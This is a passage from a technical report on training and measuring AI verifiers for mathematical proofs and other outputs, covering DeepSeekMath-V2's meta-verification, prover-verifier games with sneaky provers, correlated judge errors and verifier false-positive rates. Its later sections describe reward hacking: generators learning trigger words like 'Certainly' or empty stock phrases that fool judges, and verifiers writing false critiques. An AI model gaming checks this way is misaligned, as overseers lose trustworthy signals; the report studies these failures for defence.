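It also holds, to a lesser degree, for the trusted base. According to the manual, a person who runs the full comparator procedure still has to trust, among other things, that Lean's logic is sound, that the sandbox is secure, that comparator's code is correct and that no bug fools every kernel at once. Con-leche addresses much of this, but an AI wrote both con-leche and the proof that it is sound. To trust con-leche, a person has to trust that "accepts" in the soundness theorem means what the running program does, and that the model in set theory rules out a false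 result. This is the problem of faithful statements again, but here people have to solve it only once.

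## Training a neural network to judge outputs

When a claim has no formal statement, only a learned verifier can check it automatically. What the verifier learns depends on the labels on its training examples and on what the training rewards. Most of the detailed published work uses mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which suit this training because experts usually agree on whether a proof is right. A verifier for business plans would be harder to build, since people would disagree about the labels.

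### What the labels record

The easiest way to label a solution is to record whether its final answer is correct, as Cobbe and colleagues did for school arithmetic. A program can compare the answers, so a developer can label millions of solutions. But this method overlooks bad reasoning when the final answer is correct, and it can't be used for the many advanced problems that require a proof and have no final answer to compare.

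With labels for single steps, the network can also learn where an argument goes wrong. Some annotators stop at the first error, but an AI's proof often contains a fixable slip, such as a wrong symbol, before the error that ruins it. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a verifier for university-level proofs on annotations from experts who read each proof to the end, separated fatal errors from recoverable ones and suggested corrections. This work is slow, and the training set had only about 2,000 such annotations.

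Labelling a whole proof is quicker because it takes a single verdict. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left most of the labelling to AI. Three language models gave each proof five verdicts in total, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each batch of similar proofs, and the researchers threw out the whole batch if people disagreed with the models too often. Of 30 batches, 18 passed. This produced 20,904 labelled examples with less than 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours for labelling them all by hand.

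In the batches that passed, people agreed with 94.3% of the labels, so roughly one label in 18 was wrong by human standards. Requiring unanimity also favours proofs that are easy to judge. If all three models overlook the same error, the proof goes into the training set labelled as correct.

The balance of correct and wrong proofs in the training data also affects how a verifier judges. Kong and colleagues sent their experts the proofs that were hardest to judge. Most turned out to be wrong, and a verifier trained on them rejected too many correct proofs. The researchers therefore had models repair the faulty proofs using the experts' corrections, and added to the training data about 1,200 repaired proofs that strong models accepted. The share of correct proofs that the verifier accepted rose from 57% to 81%, while the share of wrong proofs it caught fell from 80% to 77%.

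### A verdict or a critique

A verifier can return a score alone or write a critique first. Most of the recent ones write a critique. This lets the network reason at length before it gives a score, and the critique shows a person or the generator what to fix. Training can still reward only the score, without grading the critique.

Yang and colleagues point out that with only two possible verdicts, even a random guess earns the reward half the time, so training often reinforces bad reasoning that happened to reach the right verdict. Early in training, their verifiers tended to accept proofs after a superficial look, because pointing out an error takes more words than approving a proof. One standard training method gives every response the same total weight, so each word of a short response counts for more, and this made the superficial approvals more common. Another standard method gives every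 word the same weight, and it produced longer and longer critiques full of repetition. The researchers combined the two, with 60% of the weight on the first, and had another language model disqualify critiques that looped or broke off abruptly. That model judged only the writing and did not check the mathematics.

Kong and colleagues trained a verifier by rewarding the content of its critiques. Another model compared each critique with an expert's annotation and set the reward by how well they matched. The verifier caught 72% of wrong proofs in a test, compared with 67% for one they rewarded only for its verdicts. The test had 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs. The better argument for rewarding critiques comes from researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, who saw that a verifier could earn full marks with a false critique.

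### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and also judges them. The researchers began with 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website's contest archive, favouring olympiad problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap scored 0.

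The verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarizes any faults it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts gave the proof a score of s, the verifier's reward is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left(1 - |s' - s|\right),$$

where R_format is 1 if the response contains both a critique and a score, and 0 otherwise. For a proof that the experts scored 0.5, the verifier earns 1 for the same score and 0.5 for either of the others.

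This formula does not depend on the critique's content. For example, a verifier could correctly give a 0 to the earlier faulty argument that two even numbers always have an even sum because 2 + 4 is 6 and 10 + 12 is 22, but falsely claim that 10 + 12 is not 22. It would still receive the full reward. Training on this reward can therefore produce a network that recognizes bad proofs, perhaps by their style, and reports nonexistent faults to explain its scores. Anyone who used such a critique to repair a proof would try to fix the wrong thing.

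DeepSeek's remedy is meta-verification, which means checking the critique. Experts scored a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the faults were real and justified the verifier's score. The researchers trained a second network, the meta-verifier, to predict the experts' scores, and multiplied its verdict into the reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

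R_score is the earlier term 1 − |s′ − s|. Because the terms are multiplied together, a critique that the meta-verifier scores as 0 gets a reward of 0, even if the verifier gave the proof the right score.

Meta-verification made the verifier's critiques more trustworthy, raising their average quality from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. The 0.96 may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the meta-verifier that measured quality also supplied the reward during training. The verifier could have learned to write the kind of critique to which the meta-verifier gives high scores.

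### Rewarding the generator

Next, Shao and colleagues trained the generator, using the verifier's score s as a reward for each proof. They had noticed that a generator asked to judge its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore required the generator to follow each proof with a critique and a score s′ of its own, and rewarded both parts:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \left[\,0.76\, s + 0.24\, \left(1 - |s' - s|\right) R_{\text{meta}}\right]$$

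The first term rewards a good proof. The second rewards an accurate self-assessment, and R_meta is now the quality of the generator's own critique. Some examples show what this encourages, assuming that R_meta is 1:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for the same proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, because the verifier missed a fatal flaw | 0 | 0.76 |

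The generator earns more by reporting a fatal flaw than by concealing it only if the verifier has also found the flaw. If the verifier has missed it, the formula mildly punishes honesty, and reporting the flaw lowers the generator's reward by 0.24.

### Retraining without people

As a generator improves, its remaining errors become harder to find, and a verifier trained on the old errors catches fewer of them. DeepSeek retrained its verifier in several rounds on the generator's new proofs. At first, experts labelled these proofs with help from the verifier's critiques, but labelling took longer as the problems got harder.

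Shao and colleagues then automated the labelling. The verifier critiques and scores each proof n times. Whenever a critique reports a fault, the system runs m meta-verifications, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1. The system discards any other proof or sends it to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and the researchers' quality checks found that they agreed well with expert judgment.

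The automatic labeling procedure works because confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and because repeated checks find more faults. Suppose a single check has a 10% chance of catching a particular flaw. If the checks were independent, 64 of them would all miss it only about once in 850 times. But the same network makes every check, so they are not independent. If the network lacks the knowledge needed to spot the flaw, its chance of catching it is close to zero every time, and 64 checks are hardly better than one. The procedure would then label the flawed proof as correct, and the next verifier would learn from that label.

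DeepSeek used the same repetition on the hardest contest problems, with one model both writing and checking the proofs. The model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and checked each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then paired each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques, mostly ones reporting faults, and wrote one revised proof per critique. The search continued for up to 16 rounds and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 checks.

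Mathematical experts graded the best proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with part of another | 73.8% |
| Putnam Competition 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with most of the other | 118 of 120 points |

The first two results are at gold-medal level, and the highest human score on that Putnam was 90. The proofs of all the fully solved problems had passed 64 checks. On the other problems, the model usually identified real faults in its own proofs. This is good evidence that a network can learn to judge difficult proofs, although it comes from only 24 problems.

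Other systems have since done better in contests. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. In July 2026 a model called dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company RedNote, achieved the first perfect score by an AI, 42 out of 42 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The 722 manuscripts OpenAI released that October were about research problems rather than school contests.

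DeepSeek's method is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applied its search procedure to a compact model. NVIDIA officially entered the 2026 IMO with a system that worked entirely in ordinary language, without a proof assistant, and scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain that they largely kept DeepSeek's rewards but dropped the term for honest self-assessment. The system evidently didn't need that term to write good proofs, but the result doesn't show whether dropping it made the generator less honest about its own errors.

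### The prover–verifier game

DeepSeek's generator was trained to write good proofs, and any proof that fooled the verifier was a by-product. In a prover–verifier game, the developer also trains a generator to fool the verifier, so that the verifier can learn from the attempts. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which was run at OpenAI. The experiment is now dated, since it used models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems that current models solve easily, but later work still uses the paper's definitions.

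Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that are legible, meaning easy for a person or a weaker model to check. They first trained a model only to get correct answers. It became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, went through each problem in several ways and ended up largely unintelligible.

The game has a verifier and two provers. The helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns them for wrong solutions that convince it. Both provers are the same network with different instructions. As before, v(x, z) is the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for a solution z to a problem x. Write c(x, z) = 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Completeness then means that the helpful prover's solutions are always right and always score 1. Soundness means that for every problem x and every prover π′ in a set H,

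$$c(x, \pi'(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x, \pi'(x)) = 0.$$

This condition is much weaker than the soundness of a kernel, because the set H contains only models of the same family as the helpful prover. No neural network meets even this condition exactly, so Kirchner and colleagues relaxed it further for the experiment and required only a low false positive rate against sneaky provers that had received limited training.

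With h for the helpful prover and s for the sneaky one, the verifier's utility is

$$R_V = -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big) - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(v(x,s(x)),\,c(x,s(x))\big),$$

where the loss ℓ is zero only when the score matches the truth. The provers' combined utility is

$$R_P = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x))\big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\, r\big(v(x,s(x)),\,1-c(x,s(x))\big).$$

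The second input to r is 1 when the prover has done its job, meaning that a helpful prover's solution is correct or a sneaky prover's solution is incorrect. The function r must give any solution that does the job a higher reward than any that doesn't. Among solutions that do the job, it must give higher rewards to those the verifier scores higher.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier moves first and the provers respond as well as they can. If some wrong solution could earn a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to it, which would increase the verifier's loss. To minimize its loss against the provers' best responses, the verifier therefore has to score every wrong solution at zero.

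The theorem assumes that the provers can be any function from problems to solutions, which real networks can't be. Nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium, either. "Right" also refers only to the final answer, so a verifier that ignored the argument, solved the problem itself and compared answers would satisfy the theorem. The experiment avoided this by using verifiers too weak to solve the problems on their own.

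### The experiment and the human trials

In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect. They then trained the provers against this verifier. The problems came from the arithmetic collection of Cobbe and colleagues, with 100,000 similar ones added, and the verifiers and provers never trained on the same problem.

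The provers' reward had to be chosen carefully to keep the verifier from scoring well just by recognizing which prover wrote a solution. If helpful solutions are nearly always right, sneaky ones are nearly always wrong, and the two differ in style, the verifier can do this and never learn to check the arithmetic. At the end of the first round, a very small network could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly, but by the last round it did no better than chance. The reward that achieved this gave a flat penalty to any solution with a below-average score, even if the prover had done what it was supposed to do. This violates the theorem's first condition. With a reward closer to the theorem, the provers stayed easy to tell apart throughout, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

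The verifier's size also mattered. Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but was unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover may be able to predict the mistakes of a network so similar to itself, though they could not rule out that different settings would have helped. If their explanation is right, it is a concern for DeepSeek's design, in which one network ended up as both prover and verifier.

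To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new sneaky provers against them. These provers took longer to fool verifiers from later rounds. After the first round of training, none of them fooled a verifier one-hundredth the prover's size within 8,000 training steps.

The researchers also tested whether people could check the solutions. In the main trial, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, without feedback on their performance. The researchers excluded four people whose answers were no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. The contractors were less accurate and slower on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers. On the helpful prover's solutions, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved far fewer problems.

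People also seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but this result is weak. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their answers.

Training for legibility reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss a legibility tax, and suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution to be readable.

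### Separating solving from explaining

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* tried this suggestion in February 2026. The researchers first trained a solver to get correct answers and then left it fixed. A second model, the faithful translator, rewrites the solver's work to make it easy to check, but must keep the solver's answer even if that answer is wrong. A sneaky translator sees the correct answer and writes a convincing solution that reaches a different answer. As before, the verifier tries to tell right answers from wrong ones.

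In this version, completeness requires the verifier to accept whenever the faithful translator is right, but no longer requires the translator to be right. The paper proves that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Soundness here covers every possible text, which is more ambitious than covering one family of models. But the proof assumes a verifier that can classify every solution perfectly, and training requires a known correct answer to every problem. For example, the training reward penalizes the faithful translator for sounding convincing when the solver is wrong, so applying the penalty requires knowing that the solver is wrong.

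The researchers used old, small models, with Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier. On 1,024 test problems in school arithmetic, the accuracy figures were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Solver before training | 9.6% |
| Solver after training | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game, reproduced with the same models | 22.3% |

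The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost disappeared. This was close to inevitable, because the translator is given the solver's final answer and told to end with it. The 22.3% figure probably also overstates the tax. The reproduction differs from the original in several ways, and the researchers say that its prover may have scored lower because it lacked space to reason before answering.

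The researchers ran no human trials to test whether the translations are easier to check, and one of their examples is a little worrying. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. In the last round, the faithful translator gives 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and answers 126. The faithful version is shorter than it was before training, but anyone checking it has to notice the missing addition and do it themselves.

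Separating solving from explaining is still sensible, because it lets a developer improve the explanations without making the solver worse. It is not yet clear whether this works with current models and on proofs that people struggle to check.

### What this training can promise

A verifier trained against a generator should resist the kinds of error that generator produced. Kirchner and colleagues showed that this resistance can extend somewhat further, since new attackers trained with different rewards took longer to fool their later verifiers. But those attackers came from the same family of models and worked on the same kind of problem. The researchers note that there is no simple way to test a verifier against every prover, even within one family.

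Even a much stronger verifier, such as the one in NVIDIA's system, can still fail. The system ran eight checks with each of two differently trained networks and accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave full marks. Moshkov and colleagues later had a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic grade 300 of its proofs. By the jury's grades, one network alone would have accepted eight wrong proofs. The other network rejected six of those, so the combination accepted only two, but it also rejected about four-fifths of the correct proofs.

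One of the two remaining proofs had only a minor formal flaw. The other was wrong. A counterexample refutes its conclusion, and the outside jury gave the proof a 0. It had passed all 16 checks and eight more by a third NVIDIA network. All three networks descend from the same model, so these 24 unanimous checks were much weaker evidence than 24 independent checks would have been.

An outside jury doesn't always catch the verifiers' mistakes. At the IMO, NVIDIA's verifiers and the jury both estimated the system's total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from the two problems the system failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the models share. Two points are not much evidence, but the networks were all trained on similar text, so they probably share some blind spots.

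A developer who has trained and tested a verifier can therefore claim that it withstands a particular generator at a particular point in its training. If the generator trains further, or a stronger one replaces it, the developer has to test the verifier again and probably retrain it.

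## Measuring a learned verifier's errors

The false positive and false negative rates that are acceptable in a learned verifier depend on whether it is used as a filter or as a training reward. A filter that accepts only 1% of wrong outputs can still be nearly useless if correct outputs are rare. A verifier used as a reward can work well with much higher error rates, or ruin the generator with lower ones, depending on whether the generator can learn to cause the errors.

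### What an acceptance tells the user

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 proofs, 10% of them correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts 95 of the 100 correct proofs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 68% of the accepted proofs (95 out of 140) are correct.

Another example has much harder problems, where only 0.1% of the proofs are correct, and a stricter verifier with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 proofs, it accepts 95 of the 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted proofs are correct, even though the verifier makes fewer mistakes than the first one.

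Both results come from Bayes' rule. If a share π of all outputs is correct, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, known as the verifier's precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR})}{\pi\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}},$$

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

The second case arises when a developer searches through many attempts at a hard problem. If a model solves the problem once in a thousand tries, the developer has to generate thousands of attempts to have a good chance of a correct one. Each thousand contains, on average, one correct attempt and ten wrong ones that the verifier accepts, and generating more doesn't improve this ratio. A sound kernel avoids this problem because it never accepts a wrong proof, however many the generator submits.

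For 95% of accepted proofs to be correct in the second case, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 20,000. If a verifier accepts none of n wrong proofs, we can be 95% confident only that its true false positive rate is below about 3/n, so establishing a rate of 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 wrong proofs. Current benchmarks for grading proofs have a few hundred.

Error rates also change with difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers on problems with known answers. The verifiers rejected correct solutions more often as the problems got harder. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey of 58 studies, reports that false negative rates in this work rose from 0.6% on the easiest quarter of the problems to 49% on the hardest. One cause is that a verifier often solves the problem itself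 and compares answers. Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

### How well models grade proofs

In July 2026, Kong and colleagues published a test with 888 AI-written proofs in university-level mathematics, each judged by experts. The table shows how some leading models of the time did. Its last column applies Bayes' rule to a batch in which 10% of the proofs are correct.

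| Model | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Share of accepted proofs that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting | 26.7% | 21.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 23% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.1% | 17.5% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 15% |

These figures are probably worse than the same models would achieve on ordinary proofs, because the researchers selected proofs on which a verifier's repeated verdicts had disagreed. Stronger models have also come out since. But developers usually need a verifier for difficult cases, so the figures are still a reason for caution.

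The models in the table differ as much in strictness as in skill. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 correct proofs, and in 94 of these cases it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. It rejected 73% of the wrong proofs, but 55% if we count only the rejections whose explanations agreed with the experts'.

The wording of a verifier's instructions can change its error rates a lot. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters judge 204 competition proofs, taking the majority of five verdicts. With a general-purpose prompt, the model accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs (its recall), but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct (its precision). A stricter prompt raised precision to 58% and lowered recall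 to 87%. Precision was also low because few proofs in the collection were correct, so a precision figure means little unless we know what share of the tested outputs were correct.

With a third prompt, the model's precision on the same proofs rose from 23% to 54% after it was trained as a verifier. Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the trained model on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half the solutions were wrong, so guessing would give a precision of 50%. The model's precision was 60% before training and 63% after, a difference within the noise. The researchers suspect that it had mostly learned to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, rather than to follow the mathematics better.

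Superficial judgments of this kind can score well on benchmarks. In a popular collection of graded proofs, models often got geometry wrong, and some of the best models separated the parts of a proof with a row of dashes. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that called a proof right only if it contained the dashes and the problem didn't mention a triangle. The rule was correct 65% of the time, which was better than GPT-4.1. The collection's human graders were right an estimated 90.4% of the time, and the best model agreed with their labels 87.7% of the time, so the collection can hardly distinguish between verifiers that are better than that model.

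### Why repeated checks help less than expected

An obvious remedy for error rates this high is to check each output several times, preferably with different models, since one model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Researchers often call language models used this way "judges". If nine judges each miss a certain flaw 30% of the time, and their errors are independent, all nine will miss it with probability 0.3⁹, or about 2 in 100,000.

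But different language models tend to make the same mistakes too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent votes:

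$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Two independent judges would both miss the flaw in our example with probability 0.3², or 9%, which is more than 4,000 times the probability that nine independent judges would all miss it. This is only a rough guide to how a panel would perform, but the measured results are similar. Each model was wrong about a third of the time, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. Nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one pair in the whole test. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

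Some of these errors may not be real, because people often disagreed about the sentences too. If a question is ambiguous and nine models all choose the reading that 45 of the 100 people chose, Kohli counts nine errors. But this disagreement can't explain most of the result. On pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of votes rose only to 2.7. On a different test, where the models had to pick the better of two responses, it was 2.0. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

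Using models from different companies didn't help much either. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. On every test, the best single model roughly matched or beat the whole panel. Mahdavi and colleagues also found that combining different judges of proofs rarely beat the best single judge.

These tasks are much simpler than grading a proof, but Kong and colleagues' results show that repeated checks of proofs are far from independent. Their final verifier accepts a proof only if it passes eight separate checks by the same network. A single check accepted 23% of the wrong proofs in a test of 94. If the checks were independent, a wrong proof would pass all eight about 8 times in a million, but 15% of them passed. The correct proofs show the same dependence. A single check accepted 81% of them, so only 19% would have passed eight independent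 checks, but 79% passed all eight.

The eight checks were still useful because they cut false positives by about a third and rejected few additional correct proofs. But multiplying their error rates together and reporting the result as the system's reliability would be a mistake.

### From filter to reward

In training, an acceptance becomes a reward of 1 and a rejection a reward of 0. A common method has the generator write several outputs for the same problem and then makes those with above-average rewards more likely. What counts is therefore the difference between what correct and wrong outputs earn. A correct output earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference is

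$$J = 1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}.$$

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether outputs are correct, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how training proceeds. With p for the probability that the generator's output is wrong,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

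where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong outputs gradually disappear. At zero the generator drifts without improving, and below zero wrong outputs take over. As long as J is positive, its size affects only how long training takes. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python problems with random errors in the rewards, they found the predicted turning point at J = 0.

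Unlike precision, J doesn't depend on how many outputs are correct, so a verifier that is bad at filtering outputs can still be a good reward. The stricter verifier in the Bayes example has J = 0.94, although 91% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. According to the equation, training against it would still improve the generator, a little under 30% as fast as training against a perfect checker.

All this assumes that the errors are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. A systematic error also depends on some other feature, such as the format of the answer or a particular word. A generator can learn to produce or avoid that feature, so the error rates change during training. Exploitable false positives are therefore always systematic.

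### Random errors

Generators can still learn when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. In an experiment included in *Checking the Checkers*, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar results for programming. They used unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, and randomly reversed the results for whole groups of outputs. With up to 20% of the groups reversed, the model finished within one percentage point of normal training, and with 30% it finished about two points behind. But the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points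 better.

Reversing the verdicts on a whole group is a fairly mild kind of error. The generator learns by comparing outputs within a group, so a reversal teaches it the exact opposite of what it should learn. If this happens 20% of the time, the reversed updates cancel some of the correct ones, leaving 60% of the signal on average. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on single outputs instead, a rate of only 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, although they ran this version only twice.

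Other experiments have had worse results. A Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4, well above zero. In work by El Mansouri and colleagues, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, which seems to be partly due to their training settings. In practice, training also stops after a fixed time, so a model that errors have slowed down may never catch up.

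Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, seem to contradict the optimists. They argue that some earlier experiments on wrong labels accidentally included many correct ones. After removing these, they found that training on wrong labels made a model 8% to 10% worse at mathematics than training on clean data. When the task was translating questions into database queries, real mistakes by human annotators made a model 5% to 12% worse. But these errors were not random, and the wrong labels in mathematics came from a model's own wrong answers, so they rewarded mistakes that the generator was already inclined to make. Random reversals don't favor those mistakes, which is probably why they do less damage.

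### Errors that a generator learns to trigger

To study the effects of systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. A program can check the answers perfectly, so they could introduce one flaw at a time into the checker and still measure the models' true accuracy.

Systematic false negatives caused only delays, even in an extreme case. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which made its false negative rate almost 100% at first. One of the models learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally.

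False positives did more lasting harm. When the checker accepted any answer fairly close to the right one, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 training steps. Almost every answer then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer favored precision, and the generator's accuracy stopped improving. The researchers then halved the accepted range, keeping only answers on one side of the right one. This checker had a lower initial false positive rate, and so a higher J, but the results were worse, especially for one of the models. The generator had apparently learned to overestimate or underestimate.

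Other planted flaws made the checker accept any output containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a flawless checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The generator could add "Certainly" to the start of an otherwise careful solution, but to include "python" it began writing code it couldn't run and making up the result.

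Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Here S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A*(y) is how much better output y is than others for the same problem, according to the true checker. When the trigger is common at the start, training tends to collapse if C(t) is negative and usually plateaus if C(t) is positive. Rare triggers with a negative C(t) tend to disappear before they do any harm. A developer would need to know the trigger to calculate any of this, but in practice nobody has found the dangerous triggers.

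Generators learn to exploit unintended flaws in the language models that developers use as judges. *Checking the Checkers* describes tests in which Llama-3-70B accepted short, meaningless responses 81% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and o1 6%. These models are old, but larger models in the tests were not reliably better at rejecting such responses. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the generator's outputs became the same stock phrase. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

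A generator can take many training steps to find a trigger. In one experiment, researchers gave a judge eight biases, and generators learned to exploit six of them, taking between 68 and 478 training steps. A short, successful training run is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe for a longer one.

### When the score rises and the quality falls

A generator can also drift towards outputs that a verifier scores highly without finding any single trigger. Researchers call this overoptimization. The verifier's scores keep rising after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. Cobbe and colleagues saw a version of this without training the generator against the verifier. Their arithmetic verifier began to choose worse solutions when it had more than 400 candidates to choose from.

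Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator reached a true score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognized over 90% of the correct results, so measuring recall would not have revealed the smaller judge's problem. The researchers ran each version only once and can't tell which of the smaller judge's errors were responsible.

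Zhou and colleagues measured how much harder a stronger generator's mistakes are to catch. They had the same verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, check mathematical solutions by different models. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which makes the solution look sound. J cannot exceed the share of wrong outputs the verifier rejects, so it was at most 0.17 for Qwen3-32B.

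As a result, filtering improves accuracy only slightly. Suppose the stronger generator is right 80% of the time. Even if the verifier accepts all the correct solutions, it also accepts 83% of the wrong ones, so the share of correct answers rises only from 80% to about 83%.

Zhou and colleagues compared different generators, and nobody has yet shown the same fall for one generator as it trains. Some related evidence comes from a medical experiment in which a weak judge gave credit for items on a checklist. During training, the share of its newly awarded credits that were wrong grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

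### Hardening a verifier

Developers can train a judge on the outputs that fooled it. The most thorough test in *Checking the Checkers* is by Li, Wu and Liu, who searched for phrases that made a judge accept wrong answers and then trained the judge to reject them. The average number of false positives per generator training run fell from 655 to 42. False positives had caused eight collapses across two datasets, and none of these occurred with the retrained judge. The typical improvement was smaller, with the median falling from 168 to 40, but the worst runs are the ones that matter to a developer.

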